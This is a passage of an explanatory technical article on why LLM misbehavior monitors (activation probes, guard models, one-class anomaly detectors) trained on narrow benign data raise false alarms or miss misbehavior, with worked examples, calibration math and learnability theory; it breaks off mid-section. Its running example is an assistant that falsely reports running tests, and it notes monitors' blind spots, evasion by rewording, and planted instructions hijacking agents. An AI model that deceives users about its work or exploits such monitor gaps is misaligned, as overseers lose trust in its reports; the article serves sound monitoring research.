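# Why misbehavior detectors trained on narrow benign data fail when normal behavior is diverse

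## What misbehavior detectors learn from benign examples

A misbehavior detector is a program that monitors a large language model and raises an alarm when the model or its user appears to be doing something unsafe. For example, a user might ask for help breaking into a network, or the model might tell a user that it ran a test when it ran none. Developers want detectors because training a model to behave well works only most of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) justifies monitoring requests to Google's Gemini models on the grounds that current training does not make refusals robust enough.

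*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a common problem in monitoring advanced models for rare misbehavior, which is that developers have plenty of examples of good behavior but only a handful of bad. Detectors therefore depend heavily on benign reference data, the examples of acceptable behavior that developers use to train a detector or set its alarm level. This data can be enormous and still cover few kinds of behavior. A million chats about recipes, for example, contain no Python. Benign shift is acceptable behavior that appears later and looks unlike the reference data, and a detector can handle it badly in several ways.

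Suppose a company runs an assistant and wants to catch it deceiving users. Its engineers take their benign reference data from the company's only product so far, an English chat service. Then the company opens the assistant to everybody, and people bring it code to fix, letters to translate, short stories to write and contracts of several hundred pages. Almost all of this is harmless, but in one coding session the assistant reports that every test passed when it never ran them. This variety is realistic. The benign data that Kramár and colleagues assembled includes everyday chat, coding requests, innocent questions about famous hacks, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

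### What a detector reads

A detector can read the conversation itself, as a guard model does. A guard model is a separate language model that developers have trained or prompted to label conversations safe or unsafe. Running a second large model over all traffic is expensive, and Kramár and colleagues point out that it could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first.

The option that takes less computation is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these arise in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list. The running total is called the residual stream. In some of the models examined in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety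 Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), the list holds about 4,096 numbers, so each token can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that how far a point lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

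A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, stores one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies and adds to get a score for each token, then averages over the conversation:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the n tokens, w is the learned direction and b is a constant. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Developers can also combine the two kinds of detector in a cascade, where a probe screens everything and passes only the doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate judge.

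### What a detector learns from

The choice between text and activations is separate from the choice of training examples. A supervised detector trains on labeled examples of both benign behavior and misbehavior, and learns whatever separates them. Most probes and guard models are supervised. Chen and colleagues argue that this approach is weak because misbehavior changes, as people invent new ways around a model's safeguards and new kinds of harm appear that no label covers. A supervised detector also relies on the assumption that the cases it will face come from the same distribution as its training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls the closed-set assumption.

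A one-class detector learns only from benign examples and scores how unusual a new input is. Other names for this technique include anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection. One common version computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the input's distance from the mean of the benign examples, measured in units of their spread in each direction. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a guard model, which judges whether an input is safe, from a one-class detector, which judges whether the input resembles its training data.

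A detector trained only on benign examples uses how unusual an input is as a loose proxy for whether it is harmful. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) starts from a probability distribution of normal behavior with density p⁺(x), and defines an anomaly as any x for which p⁺(x) is at or below some small value τ. By this definition, an input is anomalous because it is improbable, whether or not it is harmful. The detector also has only an estimate of p⁺, based on whatever reference data its developers had. Finally, the method requires normal behavior to be concentrated in a small region of the space of possible inputs, which is easy to believe for English small talk but much harder to believe for everything people legitimately ask of a general assistant.

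### Setting the threshold

Each of these detectors scores a case and flags it if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers usually first choose a tolerable false alarm rate, which is the share of benign cases that the detector flags. They then score the benign reference data and put the threshold where only that share of the scores lies above it. Feng and colleagues write this condition as P(S(x) > t) = α, where S is the score, t is the threshold, x is a safe conversation of the familiar kind, and α is the tolerated false alarm rate, usually 1% in their work. Recall is the share of misbehavior cases that score above the same threshold.

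Suppose the invented company uses a one-class detector that scores chats from 0 to 100. The company accepts a 10% false alarm rate and has ten benign chats for setting the threshold.

| Traffic | Scores | Flagged at a threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| English chat, benign (reference data) | 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 26, 33, 48 | 1 of 10 |
| English chat, deceptive | 29, 52, 61, 74, 88 | 4 of 5 |
| Code, benign | 31, 43, 55, 58, 66 | 4 of 5 |
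| Translation, benign | 45, 56, 64, 70, 79 | 5 of 5 |
| Fiction, benign | 22, 38, 47, 59, 68 | 3 of 5 |
| Long documents, benign | 11, 24, 37, 42, 53 | 2 of 5 |

A threshold of 40 flags one in ten reference chats, as intended, and catches four of the five deceptive chats, a recall of 80%. But the 10% false alarm rate was only expected to hold for English chat. Across the four new kinds of traffic, the same threshold flags 14 of 20 harmless conversations, or 70%. Raising the threshold to 69 would cut those false alarms to two, but the detector would then catch only two deceptive chats instead of four. False alarms on unfamiliar traffic can therefore lead to missed misbehavior, because engineers have to raise the threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable.

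Real monitors need false alarm rates much lower than 10%. At a million benign conversations a day, even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms, and if deception is rare, nearly every alarm will be false. How low the rate should be depends on the use. Ruff and colleagues contrast medical diagnosis and fraud detection, where a miss can do serious harm, with the monitoring of large data streams, where frequent false alarms are the bigger nuisance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends that anyone who deploys a probe reset the threshold and measure the false alarm rate on their own data, which is consistent with the results in the table.

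### Three failures that look alike

The code and translations in the table show the plainest failure, in which the detector flags benign behavior because it is unfamiliar. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a model for which normal means cats. A dog is then an anomaly, while a new breed of cat is a novelty, a new region of normal that calls for an updated model. They add that the methods for detecting the two are essentially the same. So a one-class detector trained only on English chat cannot tell a harmless French letter from a lie, because both are far from its training data.

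Adding code, translation, fiction and long documents to the reference data can remove false alarms but make the detector treat misbehavior as normal. The detector makes this mistake when it describes the broader data too simply, for instance by a single center and spread. Suppose English chats score near 20 on some scale and code scores near 80. Their average is 50, so the detector would rate a deceptive conversation at 50 as most normal, even though no benign conversation scores 50. Ruff and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to large variability within the normal data, and warn that a boundary drawn too loosely leaves anomalies undetected.

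Supervised detectors can fail in a third way, by learning some difference between their two training sets other than misbehavior. Suppose engineers collect deceptive examples by having the assistant play liars in short scenes, and use ordinary chat as the benign set. A probe can then separate the two perfectly by recognizing fiction. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a case from linguistics, where a probe that seems to detect a word's grammatical category may only be identifying the word. To avoid a related confusion between dishonesty and factual error, Tyagi and Heimersheim keep only examples where the model knows the right answer.

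People confuse these failures because their symptoms overlap. If the company's monitor flags a harmless short story, the story may simply be unlike the reference data, or the probe may have learned to detect stories. Testing the probe on a plain lie in an ordinary English chat helps tell these cases apart. English chat is the most familiar traffic, so novelty has little effect on its score. If the probe misses the lie but flags the story, it has more likely learned a shortcut. If the problem is unfamiliarity, more varied reference data may be enough. If the normal region is overstretched, the detector needs a richer description of normal behavior. If the probe has learned a shortcut, the engineers need matched negatives, which are benign examples that share the incidental features of the misbehavior but not the misbehavior itself, such as scenes in which the assistant plays someone honest.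 *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also lists spurious correlations and false alarms on non-deceptive answers as separate failings of deception probes, though a single probe can easily have both.

### Why a good AUROC can hide all three

Researchers usually summarize a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random misbehavior case scores above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, the deceptive chat scores higher in 48 of the 50 possible pairs of a deceptive chat and a benign reference chat, so the AUROC is 0.96. Against the 20 unfamiliar benign conversations, it is 0.67. A benign test set of 90% English chat and 10% everything else would give 0.93, which would hide the detector's weakness on unfamiliar conversations.

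The other two failures can also occur despite a high AUROC. If a detector ranks 19 of every 20 misbehavior cases above all benign ones, but ranks the twentieth below them all because it falls deep inside the normal region, the AUROC is 0.95, even though the detector misses that kind of misbehavior at any usable threshold. A detector that relies on a shortcut can even have a perfect AUROC, because researchers often split one collection into a training part and a test part. If the lies in that collection are all in fiction and the honest answers are all in chat, a probe that detects fiction will separate them in both parts.

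Reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of traffic helps, but it doesn't show whether a single threshold works for all of them. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that illustrates the problem. Applied to the running example, it would give benign and deceptive English chats scores of 4 and 5 respectively, code 8 and 9, translations 12 and 13, and stories 16 and 17. The ranking within each kind is perfect, but the AUROC drops to 0.625 when the four are pooled in equal parts, because the score mostly sorts by kind of traffic. A single threshold low enough to catch the deceptive chats would flag every harmless piece of code.

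AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor runs at only one, usually a strict one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, warns that a high AUROC does not guarantee high recall at very low false alarm rates. Recall at a stated false alarm rate is more useful, provided that researchers also say which benign data they used to set the threshold.

### What kinds of evidence there are

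Theory can prove that a detector of a given form must fail, or needs a certain number of examples, when the data meet certain assumptions. Real activations may not meet those assumptions, and some of the proofs rely on the idea that concepts are directions, which is itself an approximation. Controlled experiments can identify the cause of a failure by changing the benign data and holding everything else fixed. This is difficult with commercial guard models because they have already seen vast amounts of safety data, and outsiders can't easily tell what would be new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore train their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set. In such controlled experiments, however, the misbehavior is often staged and the benign categories are few.

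Records of deployed systems come closest to capturing the real variety of traffic. But developers tend to change the data, the detector and the threshold together, which makes it hard to tell which change improved the results. These records also provide better evidence about false alarms than about recall, because reviewers can confirm that a flagged conversation was harmless but usually have nothing to review when the monitor misses a deception.

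## The theory of learning what is normal

A one-class detector has to derive, from a limited pile of benign examples, a rule for every input it might ever receive. Statisticians usually pose this as a problem in geometry. They treat each case as a point, for example the activations of one conversation, and look for a region C that holds most of the benign points in as little space as possible:

minimize volume(C) subject to P(C) ≥ 1 − α

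P(C) is the share of benign cases that fall inside the region, and α is the tolerated false alarm rate. Without the volume term, the region could cover all of space and the detector would never raise an alarm. The term restricts the best region to the places where benign cases are densest, which agrees with Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly as a point of low density.

### How detectors draw the region

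The one-class support vector machine comes from Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They look for a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside it. Their method converts each point x into a list of features Φ(x) and finds the flat boundary that separates the benign examples from the origin by the widest margin:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

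Here w sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its position, n is the number of reference examples, and ξᵢ is how far example i falls on the wrong side. The engineer chooses ν, which caps the share of reference examples left outside the boundary. The detector flags x if w·Φ(x) is below ρ. In practice the engineer picks a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two points, instead of computing Φ. This turns w·Φ(x) into a weighted sum of the similarities between x and some of the reference examples.

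Support vector data description encloses the data in a sphere instead. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, want a description that covers the data and includes no superfluous space, so they shrink the radius R around a center a:

minimize R² + λ Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The constant λ sets the penalty for leaving examples outside. With the popular Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance along a bell curve, the sphere and the flat boundary produce the same region. Tax and Duin's method can also tighten the sphere using negative examples, such as a few recorded cases of misbehavior.

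The Mahalanobis score needs only the mean μ of the reference data and the matrix Σ of its variances and covariances:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The detector's normal region is an ellipsoid around the mean. If benign data follow a single Gaussian distribution, this is the smallest region that holds the same share of them.

### Two clusters and a point between them

Benign traffic of several kinds does not follow a single Gaussian. Suppose English chat lies around −5 on a line and harmless code around +5, in equal amounts, each with a standard deviation of 1. Misbehavior lies around 0. The benign data as a whole has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, of which 1 comes from the spread within each cluster and 25 from the squared distance between each cluster's center and the mean. Its standard deviation is therefore 5.1.

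The table compares three detectors, each with a threshold that leaves 1% of its own reference data outside. Distances are in standard deviations.

| Detector | Distance at −5 | Distance at 0 | Distance at +5 | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian for both clusters | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | −7.3 to 7.3 |
| Distance to the nearer cluster | 0 | 5 | 0 | −7.6 to −2.4 and 2.4 to 7.6 |
| One Gaussian for English chat only | 0 | 5 | 10 | −7.6 to −2.4 |

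The single Gaussian assigns its highest density to 0, where the misbehavior is centered. Its estimate of the benign density is 1.6 times higher at 0 than at +5, whereas the true density is about 134,000 times lower at 0. If the misbehavior also has a standard deviation of 1, the detector's AUROC is 0.0004, meaning it almost always ranks misbehavior as more normal than benign behavior. More data can't help, because the fitted mean and variance would stay near 0 and 26.

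Measuring the distance to the nearer cluster shrinks the accepted region from 14.7 units to 10.3, and the detector then catches 98% of the misbehavior. But this requires knowing that there are two clusters and where they are.

A detector trained only on English chat also catches the misbehavior, but it flags practically all of the harmless code too. Code lies 10 deviations from the chat data and misbehavior only 5, so the detector scores the harmless code as more anomalous than the misbehavior. A threshold loose enough to let half of the code through would also let through nearly all of the misbehavior.

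Kernel methods can find the two clusters without cluster labels if the engineer picks a suitable kernel width. If all reference examples carry equal weight, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 scores the center of either cluster 259 times higher than the midpoint. At any width above 4.9, the two peaks merge and the midpoint again scores as the most normal point. A very narrow kernel has the opposite fault. It gives high scores only to points very close to a reference example, so new English chats that fall between the examples look abnormal. Choosing the width means guessing how far normal behavior extends beyond the examples, and benign examples alone don't determine the right choice.

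### Open space

Computer vision researchers met the same difficulty in image classifiers, which assign a known label to any picture at all. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave it a formal treatment. They use the term open space for everywhere far from the training examples, and reason that nobody has a good basis for assigning a label there. Their measure of the danger is a ratio:

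open-space risk = volume of open space labeled positive / total volume labeled positive

Both volumes are measured within some large ball around the data, because otherwise they could be infinite. The best classifier minimizes open-space risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training data. Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* makes "far" precise by drawing a ball of fixed radius around every training example and counting everything outside the balls as open space.

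To apply this to the two clusters, let "positive" mean benign, and suppose the balls cover −8 to −2 and 2 to 8. The single Gaussian accepts 14.7 units of the line. The 4 units between −2 and 2 are open space, so its open-space risk is 4/14.7, or 27%. The detector that uses the nearer cluster has an open-space risk of zero.

Scheirer and colleagues point out that linear classifiers do much worse because each one divides the whole space in two. In their example, a classifier that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs also labels a raccoon a dog, since nothing limits how far the dog side extends. A linear probe is a classifier of this kind. If engineers train one on English chat at −5 and misbehavior at 0, its boundary falls near −2.5. Harmless code at +5 is then three times as far into the misbehavior side as the misbehavior itself. Everything below −2.5 counts as benign, however strange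 it is, and within 1,000 units of the origin more than 99% of that benign side is open space. A supervised probe can therefore raise false alarms on one kind of unfamiliar traffic and miss misbehavior in another, depending only on which side of the boundary each falls.

Classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar cases. Morteza and Li (2021) show why in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*. They place two known classes at −2 and +2 and plot a common confidence score, the larger of the two class probabilities. Beyond −4 and +4, where there is hardly any data, the confidence is close to 1. Boult et al. make the general point in *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey of this field, that "uncertain is not unknown". They judged the techniques of the time insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. Bendale and Boult also warn that rejecting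 cases close to a linear boundary does not control open-space risk. A cascade that forwards only a probe's borderline scores has this weakness, because the least familiar conversations may get the most confident scores.

Scores that fall with distance from known examples do better. Bendale and Boult prove that for suitable scores of this type, some threshold reduces open-space risk to any chosen level, including zero. However, a detector at the zero-risk threshold may hardly generalize. A misbehavior monitor with this problem would flag every harmless conversation that does not closely resemble one in the reference data. Bendale and Boult's remedy is to keep adding known classes. The system labels a new input as unknown, people decide what it is, and the system adds it as a new class.

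### Why each new kind of normal narrows the gap

Adding classes has a cost of its own, which Morteza and Li derive for a detector that already knows every cluster. Their score adds up an input's closeness to all k clusters:

s(x) = Σⱼ exp(−½ dⱼ(x)²)

Here dⱼ is the Mahalanobis distance to cluster j, and a high score s indicates normal behavior. If benign data form Gaussian clusters of equal size and spread, s is proportional to the benign density, so this detector matches the ideal density-based one.

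They then place the k clusters at distance r from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another, and put the abnormal cases around the origin itself. Every cluster is r away from the abnormal cases and √2·r away from every other cluster. The gap between the average benign score and the average abnormal score is

D = A(0) − A(r) + (k − 1)(A(√2·r) − A(r))

where A(γ) is the average contribution to a case's score from a cluster whose center lies γ away from the center of the case's own group. A benign case gets A(0) from its own cluster and A(√2·r) from each of the others, while an abnormal case gets A(r) from all k. Since A falls with distance, every extra cluster raises the abnormal average by more than the benign one.

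In d dimensions, A(γ) equals 2^(−d/2)·e^(−γ²/4), which makes D proportional to (1 − a)(1 − (k − 1)a), with a = e^(−r²/4). At r = 4, ten clusters leave 84% of the single-cluster gap, fifty leave 10%, and about 56 close it entirely. At r = 6, it would take about 8,100 clusters to close it. A detector can therefore tolerate much more variety in normal behavior when misbehavior lies farther from all of it.

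The detector's error rate can rise even when D, a gap between averages, hardly changes. In simulations with 512 dimensions and r = 10, Morteza and Li raise the number of clusters from 10 to 100 and find that the detector accepts a larger share of abnormal cases, at a threshold that accepts 95% of benign ones. With more clusters, an abnormal case is more likely to land near one of them by chance. In this setup, a benign case's squared distance to its own center averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An abnormal case's squared distance averages 612 to any particular center, but about 581 to the nearest of ten centers and about 562 to the nearest of a hundred.

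Extra dimensions also make detection harder in this model, because they add noise without adding distance. The difference of 100 between those squared distances equals 7 standard deviations of the benign values in 100 dimensions, 2.2 in 1,000 and 1.1 in 4,096, which is the length of some of the activation lists in the first section. The problem may be smaller with real activations. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension if few concepts are active in any one neighborhood.

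None of this loss comes from a shortage of data, since the detector has the true centers. The loss also doesn't justify leaving kinds of benign behavior out of the reference data, because the detector would then flag that behavior.

### What no algorithm can learn from benign examples alone

The Gaussian model assumes that the detector already knows the correct shape of normal behavior. Learning theorists study the harder problem of whether any algorithm could find the boundary by itself. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a pair of distributions, one normal and one abnormal. The algorithm gets n examples from the normal one only. Detection is learnable for a family of tasks if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as n grows, at a rate that holds for every task in the family.

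The results depend on how large the family of tasks is. If it contains every possible task, detection is not learnable by any algorithm that can choose between at least two ways of dividing inputs into normal and abnormal. The proof uses tasks in which the normal and abnormal distributions overlap. A detector can avoid all errors on normal inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on abnormal inputs by flagging everything, but it can't do both where the distributions overlap, and normal examples alone don't reveal where they overlap. Detection is also not learnable when measured by AUROC if the algorithm can choose between two rankings that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

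It would be natural to blame the overlap and rule it out. Fang and colleagues do so, and detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one of the available detectors flags it.
- The available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can divide in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept as normal.

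Standard neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which means their flexibility is limited. This limit makes supervised learning possible, but it is part of the obstacle when detectors are trained only on normal data. A set of detectors with limited flexibility cannot match every possible boundary between normal and abnormal behavior, and the training data contains no abnormal examples to indicate which boundary matters.

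The matching theorem for AUROC applies to any set of rankings with VC dimension d in which any input can be ranked lowest. Detection is not learnable in this setting once there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs, which is only about 20,000 for d = 100.

Fang and colleagues also prove conditions under which detection is learnable. For one-class detection with finitely many possible inputs and no overlap, they assume that one available detector accepts everything and that at least one detector flags each input. The error can then approach its minimum if and only if the available detectors include every possible division of the inputs except the one that flags everything. For AUROC, some available ranking must be perfect for each task.

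Suppose a family has only finitely many normal distributions, over a bounded input space. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each normal distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible error both on normal cases and on every abnormal distribution that might accompany them. Under this compatibility condition, the excess error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. The condition is demanding for a misbehavior monitor, because the same detector must come close to the lowest possible error on lies, sabotage, data theft and whatever else might occur alongside the same benign traffic. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

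### A less pessimistic definition

These detectors nevertheless work reasonably well on many benchmarks. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) attribute part of the conflict between the theory and these results to the definition of learning. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, which means that for a given accuracy, a number of examples fixed in advance must be enough for every task in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still stop eventually and reach the required accuracy, but the number of examples can depend on the task and may have no upper limit.

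| Assumption about the tasks | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and abnormal regions do not overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Learnable | Learnable if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly by a known amount | Learnable | Learnable if the normal region has a known maximum width |
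| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex normal region, and a normal distribution with a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

The negative result in the first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' result because it holds for the weaker definition and for detectors of any flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove that group's earlier conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect detector exists. In their counterexample, each detector accepts the whole interval from 0 to 1 except one point. This class of detectors has VC dimension 1, but no finite sample of normal cases is enough to identify the missing point.

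If abnormal cases make up a share α of the traffic, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every task in which normal and abnormal cases don't overlap. When 1% of traffic is misbehavior, this lower bound is 0.99%. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 1%, so learning from benign examples can guarantee an improvement of at most 0.01 percentage points.

The positive results come with an explicit algorithm. If misbehavior is always more than τ away from benign behavior, any point within τ of a benign example is safe to accept. The detector therefore draws a ball of radius τ around each reference example and flags only points outside all the balls. It never misses misbehavior, and its false alarms disappear as the balls fill the benign region. But if the reference data contain only English chat, the balls will never cover benign code, and the detector will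 keep flagging it.

Filling the region can also take an enormous number of examples. If the benign region is a ball of diameter 4τ, covering it takes at least 2^d balls of radius τ in d dimensions, which is 16 in four dimensions and more than 10^1,200 in 4,096. The theorem shows that a fixed number of examples is enough, but that number may be too large to collect. The practical value of the result depends on real activations occupying far fewer dimensions than are available, which they presumably do.

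A learner that assumes the normal region is convex accepts every point that lies between benign examples. In the two-cluster example, it accepts everything between the two clusters, including misbehavior. The assumption is reasonable when benign behavior is all of one kind, but not when it is a mixture.

### Learning from several kinds of data

So far n has been the total number of examples, regardless of how many kinds they come from. In domain generalization, the theory of learning from several sources to perform well on a new one, the number of sources and the number of examples are separate quantities. Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott developed a version of this theory in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. One of their motivating problems was to classify the cells in a new patient's blood sample, given labeled cells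 from earlier patients. They treat each patient's cells as random draws from that patient's distribution, which is itself drawn at random from a population of distributions.

The bound on the error for a new patient has two main parts. The first shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of patients grows, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. A laboratory with a billion cells from three patients would therefore still know little about how patients differ.

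The simplest case, estimating an average, shows the effect in full. Take N kinds of benign traffic with n examples of each. Let B be the standard deviation between the centers of different kinds, and W the standard deviation within a kind. The variance of the estimated overall center is

(B² + W²/n) / N

With B = 5 and W = 1, as in the two-cluster example, a million examples of one kind give a typical error of 5, while a thousand examples that each come from a different kind give 0.16. Adding new kinds reduces the error more than adding examples of the same kind because kinds differ from one another much more than examples of one kind do. If B were tiny compared with W, only the total number of examples would matter.

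A similar argument applies to false alarms. Suppose a developer picks N kinds of benign traffic at random and uses a fixed detector to compute each kind's average score. The chance that the next randomly chosen kind scores higher than all of them is 1/(N + 1), barring ties, regardless of the number of examples per kind. That chance is 20% with four kinds and 1% with 99.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott studied classification with labels, so their theorem does not directly cover one-class detectors. The reasoning still applies because it concerns sampling and does not depend on the learner. It is also in tension with Morteza and Li's result, since adding more kinds of reference data leaves fewer unfamiliar cases but fills more of the space with benign clusters that misbehavior can resemble. Developers can reduce this crowding by finding features on which misbehavior lies far from every benign cluster,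 but not by simply collecting more benign data.

### Where language-model traffic breaks the assumptions

The learnability theorems all assume that the benign examples in training come from the same distribution as the benign cases in use. Benign shift violates this assumption. A developer who has only English chat cannot tell from that data whether the traffic around +5 is harmless code or sabotage. The reference data are the same in both cases, so any algorithm produces the same detector. If that detector flags a share q of the traffic around +5, it has a false alarm rate of q there in the first case and misses a share 1 − q of the sabotage in the second. The two error rates add up to 1 however many English chats the developer collects. Telling the two cases apart requires outside knowledge, such as labels, examples of code, or features that distinguish harm from novelty.

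The assumption that benign behavior and misbehavior never overlap is also doubtful. How much they overlap depends on what the detector reads. An assistant can write "All tests passed" whether or not it ran the tests, so the two cases overlap completely for a guard model that reads only the reply. Giving the guard model the full session removes some of the overlap, since the log shows which commands the assistant ran. Activations may also separate the two cases, if they reflect what happened earlier in the session. Even then, nobody knows the distance τ that the ball-drawing algorithm needs, and borderline requests make it doubtful that a single wide margin separates everything harmful from everything harmless.

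Text meets one of the favorable conditions: the number of possible conversations is finite, because vocabularies and conversation lengths are limited. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible conversations of just 1,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues' positive result for one-class detection would require a set of detectors that includes one for every possible way of labeling these conversations, and no realistic sample could identify the right detector.

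The theory also assumes separate clusters, but real kinds of traffic overlap. A contract in French is a legal document, a long document and a translation task at once, and a coding session may contain jokes. Kinds of traffic also differ greatly in size and spread, and engineers can split them almost as finely as they like, so the number of clusters, k, has no natural value. The Gaussian formulas therefore predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

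Domain generalization requires the known kinds of traffic to be a random sample of all kinds, including future ones. Developers tend to start with the data they already have, which is probably less varied than a random sample. If so, the 1/(N + 1) rule is too optimistic, and four varieties of chat might count as little more than one kind of traffic.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties and the test cases are closer to the average case than to the worst case. This explanation is plausible for accidental misbehavior, but it is less reassuring when a user wants to evade the monitor, because that user can keep rewording a request until it resembles something the detector accepts.

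## Why a threshold set on one kind of traffic fails on another

A detector's overall false alarm rate is a weighted average. If group k makes up a share πₖ of benign traffic and the detector flags a fraction fₖ of that group, then

overall false alarm rate = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + … + π_K f_K

Suppose the hypothetical company sets a threshold that flags 1% of its English chats, then opens the assistant to everyone. Benign traffic is now 70% chat, 25% code, and 5% text unlike anything in the reference data.

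| Group | Share of benign traffic | False alarm rate | Contribution to overall rate | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 70% | 1% | 0.70% | 18% |
| Code | 25% | 3% | 0.75% | 19% |
| Unfamiliar text | 5% | 50% | 2.50% | 63% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.95% | 100% |

The overall rate is four times the intended one, and the smallest group causes most of the alarms. The rate also changes whenever the mix of traffic changes, even if the detector stays the same. If unfamiliar text grows to 10% of traffic and chat's share falls by the same amount, the overall rate rises to 6.4%.

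A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate overall but a high one in one group of cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools while planted instructions try to hijack them. One monitor, which read the visible text, flagged harmless runs in 2 of 75 test cases, or 2.7%. Both cases took place in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14%. Two alarms are too few to measure the Slack rate well, but enough to show that the 2.7% rate did not apply everywhere.

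Longer sessions also raise the false alarm rate, because each step is another chance for an alarm. Gao calculates that if steps are independent, a threshold that flags 5% of harmless steps will flag 40% of harmless ten-step sessions and 64% of harmless twenty-step sessions. So a company that sets its threshold on single replies cannot reuse it for long coding sessions. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) avoid this by calibrating on whole sequences and counting a false alarm if any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold.

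### When misbehavior is rare

The cost of these false alarms depends on how rare misbehavior is. If misbehavior makes up a share r of all exchanges, and the detector has recall R and false alarm rate F, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are real = rR / (rR + (1 − r)F)

In a million exchanges with 100 cases of misbehavior, a detector with 90% recall would catch 90 cases. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9% of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 3.95%, it would raise about 39,500 false alarms, and the share of real alarms would fall to about 0.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless exchanges.

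This argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if a detector flags all 20, it can falsely flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. At that false alarm rate, a detector that flags only 70% of the break-in records still has 58% of its alarms real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them.

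He also anticipated benign shift, warning designers against any rule that might trigger on benign activity, including activity they did not know about when they wrote the rule. He doubted some low false alarm rates in an earlier evaluation because the developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data.

In the company's case, reducing false alarms on the unfamiliar 5% of traffic would help more than improving recall. Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.23% to 0.25%, while cutting the false alarm rate on unfamiliar text from 50% to 1% would raise it to 0.6%.

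### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way of setting a threshold that guarantees a chosen false alarm rate, as long as new benign cases resemble the old ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyze it for one-class detectors, but it works with any fixed score:

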